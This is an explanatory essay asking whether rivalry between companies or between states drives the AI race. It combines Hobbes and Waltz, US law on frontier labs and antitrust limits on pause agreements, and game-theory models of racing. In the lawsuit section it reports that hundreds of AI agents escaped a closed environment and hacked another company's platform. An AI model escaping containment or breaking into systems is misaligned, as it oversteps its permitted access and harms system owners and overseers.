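# AI companies under national law and states without a common authority: which rivalry drives the AI race?

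## Why do companies have a sovereign above them while states do not?

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among governments, to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, trail them by some months. Companies that build models at or near the most capable level are called frontier developers, or labs.

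This competition worries people mainly when it turns into racing, in which labs or governments develop AI faster, or with less care, than they would if they did not expect rivals to do the same. A lab that would like three more months to test a model may release it now because it expects a competitor to release first. A government may approve a risky programme for much the same reason. But a government can fine the lab, break it up, license its exports or order it to switch a model off, and no higher authority can do the same to the government. Political theorists have argued for more than three centuries about what follows from that difference, and most of the argument goes back to one book.

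### Hobbes on life without a common power

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after nearly a decade of civil war, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked how people would live if no authority could make and enforce rules for all of them. He called such an authority a common power, or sovereign, and life without one the state of nature.

Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal in ability. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but never by enough to be safe, since the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others who feel the same danger. This equality gives people roughly equal hopes of getting what they want. So when two people want a thing that only one can have, neither has much reason to back down, and they become enemies.

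Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people fight for gain; "diffidence" (an old word for distrust), which makes them fight for safety; and glory, which makes them fight for reputation. Distrust matters most in his argument. Someone who plants a field in the state of nature has to expect a band of others to take the crop, and perhaps his life, and whoever takes the field is then in the same danger from the next band. Hobbes thought the reasonable response was to strike first and keep overpowering people until nobody was left who was strong enough to be a threat.

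Hobbes adds that some people conquer because they enjoy it. Others would happily stay "within modest bounds", but they will not last long if they only defend what they have while the conquerors grow. A few ambitious people are therefore enough to make everyone else expand too, even if everyone is rational and most are not greedy.

Hobbes defined war as any period in which people know that others are ready to fight and have no assurance that they won't, even if no one is fighting. He compared it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. In a state of war nobody farms, builds or trades across the sea, because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Hobbes expected readers to find this too gloomy, so he pointed out that even in a country with laws and officers to enforce them, a man arms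 himself for a journey, locks his doors at night, and locks his chests against his own children and servants.

People in the state of nature cannot rely on promises to leave one another alone. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a contract as a mutual transfer of rights, and a covenant as a contract in which one or both parties will perform later and must be trusted to do so. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, so any reasonable suspicion is enough to cancel the obligation. Political scientists now call this a commitment problem, the inability of parties to make a promise that others can trust them to keep later. Hobbes writes in chapter 17 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He thought people understood the benefits of peace. Fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life push them towards it, and reason supplies the rules, but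 they cannot safely follow those rules while others break them.

In Hobbes's account, a common power removes the risk that whoever keeps a promise first will be cheated. Each person hands over the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same, and the sovereign then has enough force to punish anyone who breaks a promise. The first to perform can trust the other to follow, even if people are no kinder than before, because the other now stands to lose more by cheating than by following through. Hobbes thought a small alliance was not enough, since a few extra men on the other side could tip the balance. He also rejected a union for a single war, because its members would fall out again once the enemy had gone.

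Companies also need a sovereign to make large, slow investments worth the risk. In the state of nature, Hobbes wrote, there is "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain". AI labs commit billions of dollars to chips and data centres long before the revenue arrives, and they rely on courts to hold their suppliers, investors and customers to their contracts. The sovereign that could stop a race between labs therefore also makes it possible.

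### Sovereigns as gladiators

Hobbes conceded that the whole world had probably never lived in a state of nature at one time. His partial examples were peoples in America, whom he wrongly supposed to have no government beyond the family, and countries that had collapsed into civil war. He also gave the example of sovereigns, who he wrote are at all times in the "posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointing at one another, guns along their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. The term does not imply disorder.

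Hobbes never suggests that kings should covenant to set up a sovereign over themselves, as their subjects did, though his own reasoning might lead one to expect it. In *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, the international-relations theorist Hedley Bull (1981) doubted that this was an oversight. People form a commonwealth partly to defend themselves against outsiders, and mankind as a whole has no outsiders. Hobbes also thought anarchy among states was bearable, because kings who face each other like gladiators still protect their subjects' work and so spare them the misery of individuals living without a sovereign.

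Bull concluded that the armed sovereign who keeps the peace at home is also the one the neighbours fear, so Hobbes's solution to civil war makes peace between countries harder to reach. This largely explains why companies have a sovereign above them and states do not. People created states to protect themselves from one another, and companies operate within those states. Rulers have never felt the same pressure to create an authority above states.

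### Waltz's three images

*Man, the State and War* (Waltz, 1959) sorts explanations of war into three "images", according to where they place its main cause. The first image places the cause in human nature and behaviour, and the second in the state's form of government or economy. The third places it in the system of states, which is anarchic, meaning that no common authority stands above them. Waltz originally called the images "levels of analysis", but he later explained that people who think in levels slip into believing that the choice between them is a matter of taste.

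The same sorting applies to AI. Blaming the AI race on the vanity of a few founders is a first-image explanation, and blaming venture capital or the Chinese Communist Party is a second-image one. The third-image explanation is that the United States and China would each feel pressure to hurry no matter who governed them, because neither can rely on anyone else for protection.

Waltz called a system of that kind self-help, in which each state has to look after its own survival. States build up strength to balance one another, even when none of them is malevolent. They also care about relative gains, meaning who gains more, as well as whether they gain at all, and Waltz thought they care more the closer the competition is. A deal that would make both sides richer can therefore fail because it would make one side richer faster. Two countries whose best AI models are a few months apart are in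 this kind of close competition. Waltz also argued that fear of an acceptable balance tipping later can bring on a war now, and he used the First World War as his example, though many theorists hold that rivals behave better when they expect to meet again. He did not expect better governments to solve the problem, because reliable peace under anarchy would require every state to be perfect and to stay that way.

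In Waltz's account, anarchy is a permissive cause. It explains why wars can happen, since nothing prevents them, but the people and governments involved explain why a particular war happens. Similarly, the lack of a common power above Washington and Beijing leaves room for an AI race but does not explain who started it or how fast it moves. *Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009), a close re-reading of Waltz's book, finds conceptual and logical errors in the steps that took him to the third image, and traces them partly to the difficulty of fitting three kinds of cause together. Anyone who says that one kind of cause "drives" the AI race faces the same difficulty.

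### Bull's objection

The comparison between states and individuals may be a bad one. Bull accepted that Hobbes had described part of world politics correctly, but he argued that states are much harder to destroy than people. Hobbes's argument depends on individual vulnerability: the state of nature is intolerable because anyone can kill anyone, and death is final. Bull cited Spinoza's remark that every individual sleeps each night, falls ill and grows old, while a commonwealth can keep a guard posted all the time. He also drew on the military theorist Clausewitz, who held that war is always a series of blows with time to reconsider between them, and that even a defeated country may recover.

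States are also unequally exposed to attack. Great powers have less to fear than small ones, and islands have often had less to fear than countries on an invasion route, such as Belgium. Strong states therefore have much less reason than weak ones to submit to a sovereign, whereas Hobbes's individuals all have the same reason. The legal scholar David Singh Grewal (2016) adds in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* that states can learn more than individuals can about their rivals' plans. Uncertainty makes striking first look reasonable, so better information should make states less likely than Hobbes's individuals to attack out of fear.

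Nuclear weapons are the obvious objection to Bull's argument, and he raised it himself. A nuclear war could be a single blow from which no country recovers, and the weapons might make small states as dangerous as large ones. Yet he observed that this danger had not pushed states towards a world government, but had made the United States and the Soviet Union more careful out of fear. They improvised what Hobbes would have called articles of peace, such as arms control and ways of managing crises, with no sovereign to enforce them. Bull also took seriously an older tradition, which he traced to the Dutch jurist Grotius, that states can form a society with laws, trade and diplomacy without a government above them.

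Bull wrote long before modern AI, but his objection is a good test of how far Hobbes applies to it. If a state with a lead in AI could disable a rival before the rival could respond, states would be close to the position of Hobbes's individuals, and striking first or racing ahead would look reasonable to them. If a lead brings only gradual advantages that a slower state can later make up, anarchy leaves a lot of room for caution.

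### The thesis and its weak points

Put together, these ideas suggest a simple thesis about the AI race:

1. Companies inside one country have a common power over them.
2. States have no common power over them.
3. So law can stop a dangerous race among companies, and nothing comparable can stop one among states.

OpenAI and Anthropic answer to the same Congress and courts, but DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Washington can shut DeepSeek out of the American market and restrict the chips that reach it, but it cannot order the company to pause its work in China. Each lab therefore shares a sovereign with some of its rivals and is in something like a state of nature with the rest. A law that slows only American labs puts them in the position of Hobbes's first performer, who keeps his side of the bargain with no assurance that the other side will do the same. American labs have an interest in complaining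 about such a law whether or not Chinese labs are close enough for it to matter, so the size of the gap is worth checking each time someone makes the complaint.

The second step is hard to dispute as a statement about authority but weaker as one about behaviour, because Bull's examples show that states sometimes keep rules nobody can force them to keep.

Most of the problems are in the third step. Its first half infers that a sovereign will stop companies from racing because it can. Hobbes's sovereign has a single will, but the United States divides power among a president, two houses of Congress, the courts and fifty states, and any of them may doubt the danger, disagree about the remedy or be persuaded by the companies. American developers already face some law on safety and competition, so the power is not purely theoretical, but a government may hold a power for decades without using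 it.

A government may also want the race. If it believes that AI will decide its standing against a rival state, it has a reason to hurry its labs along and to call that national security. The authority that could restrain the companies would then be speeding them up, because no authority restrains the states. Which rivalry drives the race therefore depends on why governments leave labs alone. If they do so mainly out of fear of each other, the race between companies is largely a by-product of the race between states and should ease when that fear eases. If they do so out of indecision or under pressure from the industry, the labs would keep racing even without a foreign rival.

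The second half of the third step, that nothing can stop a race among states, is too strong. Hobbes argues that a covenant without a sovereign fails on reasonable suspicion, so one might still hold if the parties can see that there is little to suspect. The Cold War agreements lasted as long as they did partly because each side could watch the other's missiles. Training runs and model weights may be much harder to watch, and whether anyone could do it well enough is a practical question that neither Hobbes's theory nor Waltz's can settle.

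## What does the law already do to competition among American AI developers?

In the United States, judges already enforce AI labs' contracts, regulators police what the labs tell investors, and three states have passed laws requiring them to publish safety plans. But no federal or state rule in force limits how fast a lab may make its models more capable. The Sherman Act of 1890 even makes it risky for labs to agree to slow down.

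### Contracts, secrets and shareholders

Contract law holds a lab to its promises to customers, investors and chip suppliers, who can sue, usually for money, if the lab breaks them. It leaves the lab free to promise whatever it likes, including very fast delivery. It also limits copying a little, because the big developers' terms of service bar customers from using a model's answers to train a competing model.

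Trade-secret law forbids a company from taking a rival's confidential code, training methods or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves). Owners can sue in federal court, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. But a lead that rests on a new idea is hard to keep, because competitors may legally work out the same method themselves or hire the people who invented it. California, where most of the labs are, refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

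Under corporate law, directors of public benefit corporations, which include Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose in the company's charter. A board could cite that purpose to defend a slower release. But only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue over the balance, so an outsider who thinks the company is reckless cannot. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing lab, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its founding mission. In May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because he had sued too late, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026), so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

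Securities law forbids companies that sell shares from misleading investors, and both the Securities and Exchange Commission and investors can enforce it. In November 2026, shortly before its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the insurance industry could cover. Securities law punishes companies only for hiding such risks, so Anthropic may keep building AI after disclosing this one.

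### Liability for harm

Product liability lets people sue the maker of a defective product that injured them, often without proving that the maker was careless. Courts are still working out how far a chatbot counts as a product, mainly in suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new suits filed on behalf of individuals on 14 October 2026 by a group that had already filed a dozen.

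On the same day, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued the company in June. The eight mainly allege that OpenAI deceived parents and the public by saying ChatGPT was safe while it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped with, or failed to discourage, violence and suicide. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users lead the industry and that it wants state policies covering every AI company, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, although a Republican White House wants American labs to move fast.

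The part of these suits that bears on the race is the states' allegation that OpenAI hurried from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. If a court agreed, it could impose penalties and might order more care before each release, which would slow OpenAI but not bind its rivals. Liability also makes a company pay after the harm, which is a weak deterrent when the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

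### Export control

Export-control law, which the Commerce Department enforces, forbids companies to send listed goods and technology abroad without a licence. In AI, it mainly affects advanced chips, which American firms may not sell freely to China. These controls are meant to slow foreign developers, and they do not limit how many chips an American lab may buy or how large a model it may train at home.

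The government can still restrict or delay an American model. It has used an export-control order against Anthropic, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Washington restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice within five weeks in the summer of 2026. These actions applied to particular models and did not set a general rule about the pace of development.

### The state laws on frontier AI

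Congress has not regulated frontier AI, so three states have written their own laws, and all three rely mainly on disclosure.

California's law came first. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and address catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they too must publish a transparency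 report on a model's intended uses and the restrictions on it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, unlike the laws in the other two states.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
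| Revenue line for the heaviest duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Publish safety practices; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers; hire an independent auditor every year |
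| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general only |

Private citizens cannot sue under the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois, and no large developer is likely to give up that market to avoid the paperwork. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring treats the three states' laws as in effect a national framework.

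None of the three caps a model's size, its abilities or the interval between releases. SB 53 comes closest. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. So if a lab writes that it will stop training once a model can help make a biological weapon, California can fine it for continuing. But the lab chooses that limit and may change it, as long as it publishes the change with its reasons. The fine is also small, since $1 million is less than a day's revenue even for a company just over the law's revenue threshold.

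Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported all three laws but agrees that they are not enough. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he treats them as transparency laws that suited an earlier stage of AI. He asks for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The new agency would have power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also proposes speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves and legislation on the overall pace of development. He would have no reason to propose either if the law already included it.

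### A federal review that labs may decline

The federal government's main step in 2026 was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. He had put off signing a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs several agencies to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyberattack and cyberdefence abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a lab may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the lab choose those partners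 together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix weaknesses early.

The 30-day review that officials discussed with developers in August is narrower than the waiting period for new models that news coverage can suggest. A lab can decline to take part, and the government may ask for at most 30 days. The period ends when the lab releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before public release, and the review does not affect how fast a lab trains its next model. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for developing or releasing a model.

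A voluntary review may still slow labs. A company that hopes to sell to the government, or fears an order like the one against Anthropic, has good reason to volunteer. But informal pressure can fade quickly, and a lab cannot be sure that its rivals feel it too.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Antitrust law bars companies from agreeing not to compete, building a monopoly by unfair means, or merging when that would substantially reduce competition. A company may still outgrow its rivals by making something better. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, and private plaintiffs can all enforce the law. In AI, it protects the competition that worries people. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, called it a blessing that at least five frontier labs keep overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies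 Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

A lab can legally slow down on its own because section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, but a less careful lab may then overtake it. Labs could try to avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, but *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why that could break the law.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that no justification can save them. If the leading labs agreed to release fewer models, or to release them later, a court could treat this as limiting output and rule it illegal without considering the labs' reasons.

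If the court applied the rule of reason instead, the labs would want to argue that the pause makes everyone safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had banned its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that a group of competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is bad for people, because in its view Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

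A court might well treat a narrow pause in AI more leniently than it treated the engineers, who were protecting their fees, because the pause would be meant to prevent a catastrophe for people who never bought anything from a lab. Leniency is especially plausible if the pause begins only when a model fails an independent safety test. But no court has decided such a case, and a losing defendant pays three times the damages. Federal officials cannot promise that state attorneys general or customers won't sue. Felstead thinks the prospect of such suits is enough for a lab's lawyers to advise against signing a pause agreement.

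The legal risk of a pause also depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other labs pause similar models, and work resumes once the danger is under control. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk but also little assurance that the others will pause. The risk is higher if every lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, and highest if the labs sign a formal pact with one another. No one can trust a pause without notice, inspection and penalties for cheating, and each of those is evidence that the competitors made an agreement. Hobbes wrote that covenants need force behind them, but labs that enforced their own would take a legal risk under antitrust law.

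### Waivers, letters and joint research

The word "waiver" covers several tools that do quite different things.

A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, and the department answers in a business review letter. The FTC can give similar advisory opinions. Either would reassure a company's lawyers, but neither binds a court or a private plaintiff. General guidelines aren't binding on them either. In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into what guidance to give competitors who collaborate, and some comments asked them to protect joint safety work by AI labs.

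The National Cooperative Research and Production Act goes further, because it is a statute that courts must follow. It guarantees that courts will judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, they also face ordinary rather than triple damages. The Mercatus Center (2026), a research centre at George Mason University, cites the act in its comment to the inquiry and asks the agencies to presume that genuine AI research ventures help competition when they stick to work such as research and testing. The act could suit a shared safety-testing laboratory, but not an agreement to slow AI development, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict partners' separate research.

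The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, provides a stronger tool. The president can approve a voluntary agreement among competitors to meet a threat to national defence, and companies that follow it gain a defence against antitrust claims. To slow down under such an agreement, labs would need the White House to find that doing so serves national defence, but the administration argues that the country must stay ahead of China.

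Congress could more simply order the labs to stop at a given danger threshold. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of antitrust specialists in November. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, and the most common answer was that existing law is adequate but that guidance or a prompt review letter would help. One panellist recalled that industries have often passed off anticompetitive standards as safety measures. Another thought it dangerous to let officials trade competition against safety, because they would soon do the same for other social goals.

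### The dispute over a waiver

The question became urgent in September 2026, when several lab leaders called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He conceded that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wrote that the government would have to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations but would not have to join the discussions.

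Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed a federal safety framework but said that the labs did not have to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs in one country would set the limits for everybody. He said that rules for such an important technology should not come from commercially aligned companies "behind an antitrust waiver".

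Amodei and Altman seem to have different activities in mind, so they disagree less than it first appears. A lab can let outside evaluators in, publish its test results and delay its own model without asking anybody. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market, and an earlier Lawfare article by Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason. Altman is right that safety work of this kind needs no antitrust exemption. But a shared limit on the rate of progress is an agreement about output, and Amodei's caution about such an agreement fits the law much better.

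Gomez's point holds even if a waiver resolves the legal problems, because it wouldn't make an agreement fair to companies that had no part in writing it. A small lab that is catching up would lose most from a joint speed limit, while the leaders would keep their lead.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would leave customers with less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence, they point to the leaders' public replies to Amodei on the day his essay appeared, and to a statement that senior staff at several labs signed in July. They accept that each lab may slow down on its own, and that the labs may ask Congress for rules or an exemption.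 The case looks hard to win on those facts, since public statements of support fall short of an agreement. Still, the suit shows that the risk of private litigation is real, and a Justice Department letter would not have prevented it.

Officials were skeptical of the idea. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thinks the regulations would keep newcomers out while the exemption let the incumbents cooperate. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, ruled out voting for an exemption. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes a broad exemption rather than Amodei's narrow waiver. Critics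 of corporate power also objected. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that safety talks can go ahead without it.

Their suspicion is reasonable, but it does not address Amodei's legal point. If the labs' motives are bad, that is a reason for Congress or a regulator to set the pace, though none has offered to. A private agreement would still be no safer to sign.

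### Asking a judge to stop the race

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want an order that would bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and bar AI systems from independently carrying out or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

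The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a short, broad statute that lets plaintiffs ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as the computer systems that AI agents have broken into. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment and hacked another company's platform. It then uses the executives' own warnings against them, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes really badly.

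The plaintiffs face at least three difficulties. First, they have to show that they lost something themselves. They say they had to divert resources from other work, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They may well succeed on this point, because California's highest court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in an earlier case under this law. Second, the order they want will be harder to get, because a judge would have to decide what counts as more capable and then supervise five of the world's most complicated research programmes. Third, California courts can decline to use this law when a case would have them set complex economic policy, and whether to halt an industry looks very much like a question for legislators.

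A court order could also bind only the developers in the case, and on appeal they would certainly object that Chinese labs were continuing their work. That objection would not show that the court lacked power over those developers.

If the judge refuses, it will be because of the limits of one California statute. Congress could still limit how fast companies develop AI, much as it makes drug companies prove that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. American labs are under a common authority, which has made rules for them about theft, fraud, collusion and disclosure but none about speed. Congress would need another government's consent only for a limit that also covered Chinese labs.

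## Why would companies race when they live under enforceable law?

American law does not limit how fast labs can develop and release AI models, so a lab that cuts its testing short to release a model first keeps whatever it gains. Labs are tempted to do this because safety work takes time and much of the reward goes to whoever is ahead. Labs also don't bear all the harm from the risks they take, because a disaster would hurt careful labs as well as careless ones.

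### Two firms and a prize of 100

Suppose two equal firms compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 50. If only one goes fast, it has an 80% chance of winning, but it also creates a 20% risk of a disaster that destroys the prize for both, which lowers the prize's expected value to 80. The fast firm can then expect 64 and the careful firm 16. If both go fast, the risk that at least one of them causes a disaster is 36%, and each can expect 32.

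| What the firm can expect | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50 | 16 |
| Firm goes fast | 64 | 32 |

Going fast is better in both columns, so both firms go fast and each ends up with 32 when it could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm has misjudged the risk or wants a disaster. People outside the two firms also face a 36% chance of disaster, and neither firm counts their losses.

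A large enough fine can remove a firm's incentive to race. Going fast gains a firm 14 if its rival is careful and 16 if its rival is fast, so a fine above 16 makes care the better choice either way. If the regulator catches only half of the offenders, the fine has to exceed 32. A government can impose such a fine on firms, and if it works, nobody pays it. Two governments could face the same payoffs, but no authority above them could fine either one. The fine also has to be in proportion to the prize. For a $100 billion prize, it must exceed $16 billion, but US state laws on frontier AI cap fines at $3 million.

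The result also depends on how dangerous haste is. Suppose the fast firm still wins 80% of the time. If each fast firm adds a risk of disaster between 37.5% and 60%, a firm does best by copying its rival. Above 60%, care is better whatever the rival does, even without a fine. So self-interest alone can stop a race, but in this example it is certain to do so only above 60%, and most people would want to stop at a much lower risk.

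### When firms can hold each other back

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model of an AI race. Each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. The danger generally grows with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see a rival win. Surprisingly, it also grows when teams know more about one another's abilities.

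Real labs can change their minds as they watch their rivals. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can choose a new speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. Disaster cannot strike while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm goes above it, a disaster may strike at any time, and the danger stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever of them crossed the threshold. Until then, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

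Whether the firms race depends on how the danger compares with two cutoffs. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the smaller rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), and the higher one is (1 − g)α.

- Below the lower cutoff, the firms race, and both prefer it. The extra growth is worth more to them than the danger costs them.
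- Between the cutoffs, both firms would earn more by keeping pace with safety together, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races. Either outcome can last.
- Above the higher cutoff, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so a permanent race cannot last.

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses ground to its rival if it slows alone, but not if both slow. The two-firm example follows the same pattern, with cutoffs at 37.5% and 60%.

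Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with α = 2, β = 1 and safety moving at half of top speed, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. They set the danger at 0.9 and start one firm slightly ahead. If the leader slows down but its rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival also slows down once it has caught up, both stay safe for good and are better off. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do, and the law could help a great deal just by making the rival's restraint believable. Labs could promise each other restraint in a contract, but antitrust law makes that risky.

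Firms can sometimes provide the assurance themselves by threatening to race, without the sovereign Hobbes thought necessary. Each goes no faster than safety allows as long as the other does the same, and if either breaks away, both race forever. In the middle case this threat is credible, because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

The threat only works if firms can see what their rivals are doing, and labs often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a new model becomes visible, so a firm can race in secret for that long before its rival reacts. If the safe pace is half of top speed, a six-month delay lets the cheating firm build a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle case, cooperation can survive only up to a certain delay, provided the danger always stays below the higher cutoff. They suggest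 that outside evaluators such as METR, which tests frontier models, could shorten the delay by working inside the labs. Openness helps here, unlike in the 2016 model, because the firms can respond to what they learn.

The model simplifies AI competition by assuming that there are only two firms, that they agree on how large the danger is, and that safety improves at the same rate whatever they spend on it. Real labs disagree widely about the danger, and a lab that thinks it is small will race even if it is in fact large. In the version with a delay, only released AI systems are dangerous, although a lab could lose control of one it has not released. Cooperation also fails if safety is too far behind, because the danger continues during a pause and the leader would rather keep its lead. Since the firms count only their own lost profits, a race that suits both of them may still be terrible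 for everyone else.

### How much speed does rivalry add?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the race using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, three labs go from AI that automates coding to AI that beats the best human experts at everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the share of computing power that every lab spends on making AI more capable, and set it at the level best for the labs as a group, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

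Gan then estimates how much of the difference comes from the contest for the prize and how much from each lab ignoring the risk it imposes on the others. The contest accounts for about 65% on average, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. I would not rely on that split, because it partly follows from how he sets up the model. He chooses the strength of the contest to make the labs race at the speed he has assumed, so the contest accounts for whatever the other motives do not.

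In Gan's model, if one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. Requiring every lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, with no limit on speed, only cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but has no speed limit and no penalties. In the model, it does not slow the race.

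### People and AI models in a race game

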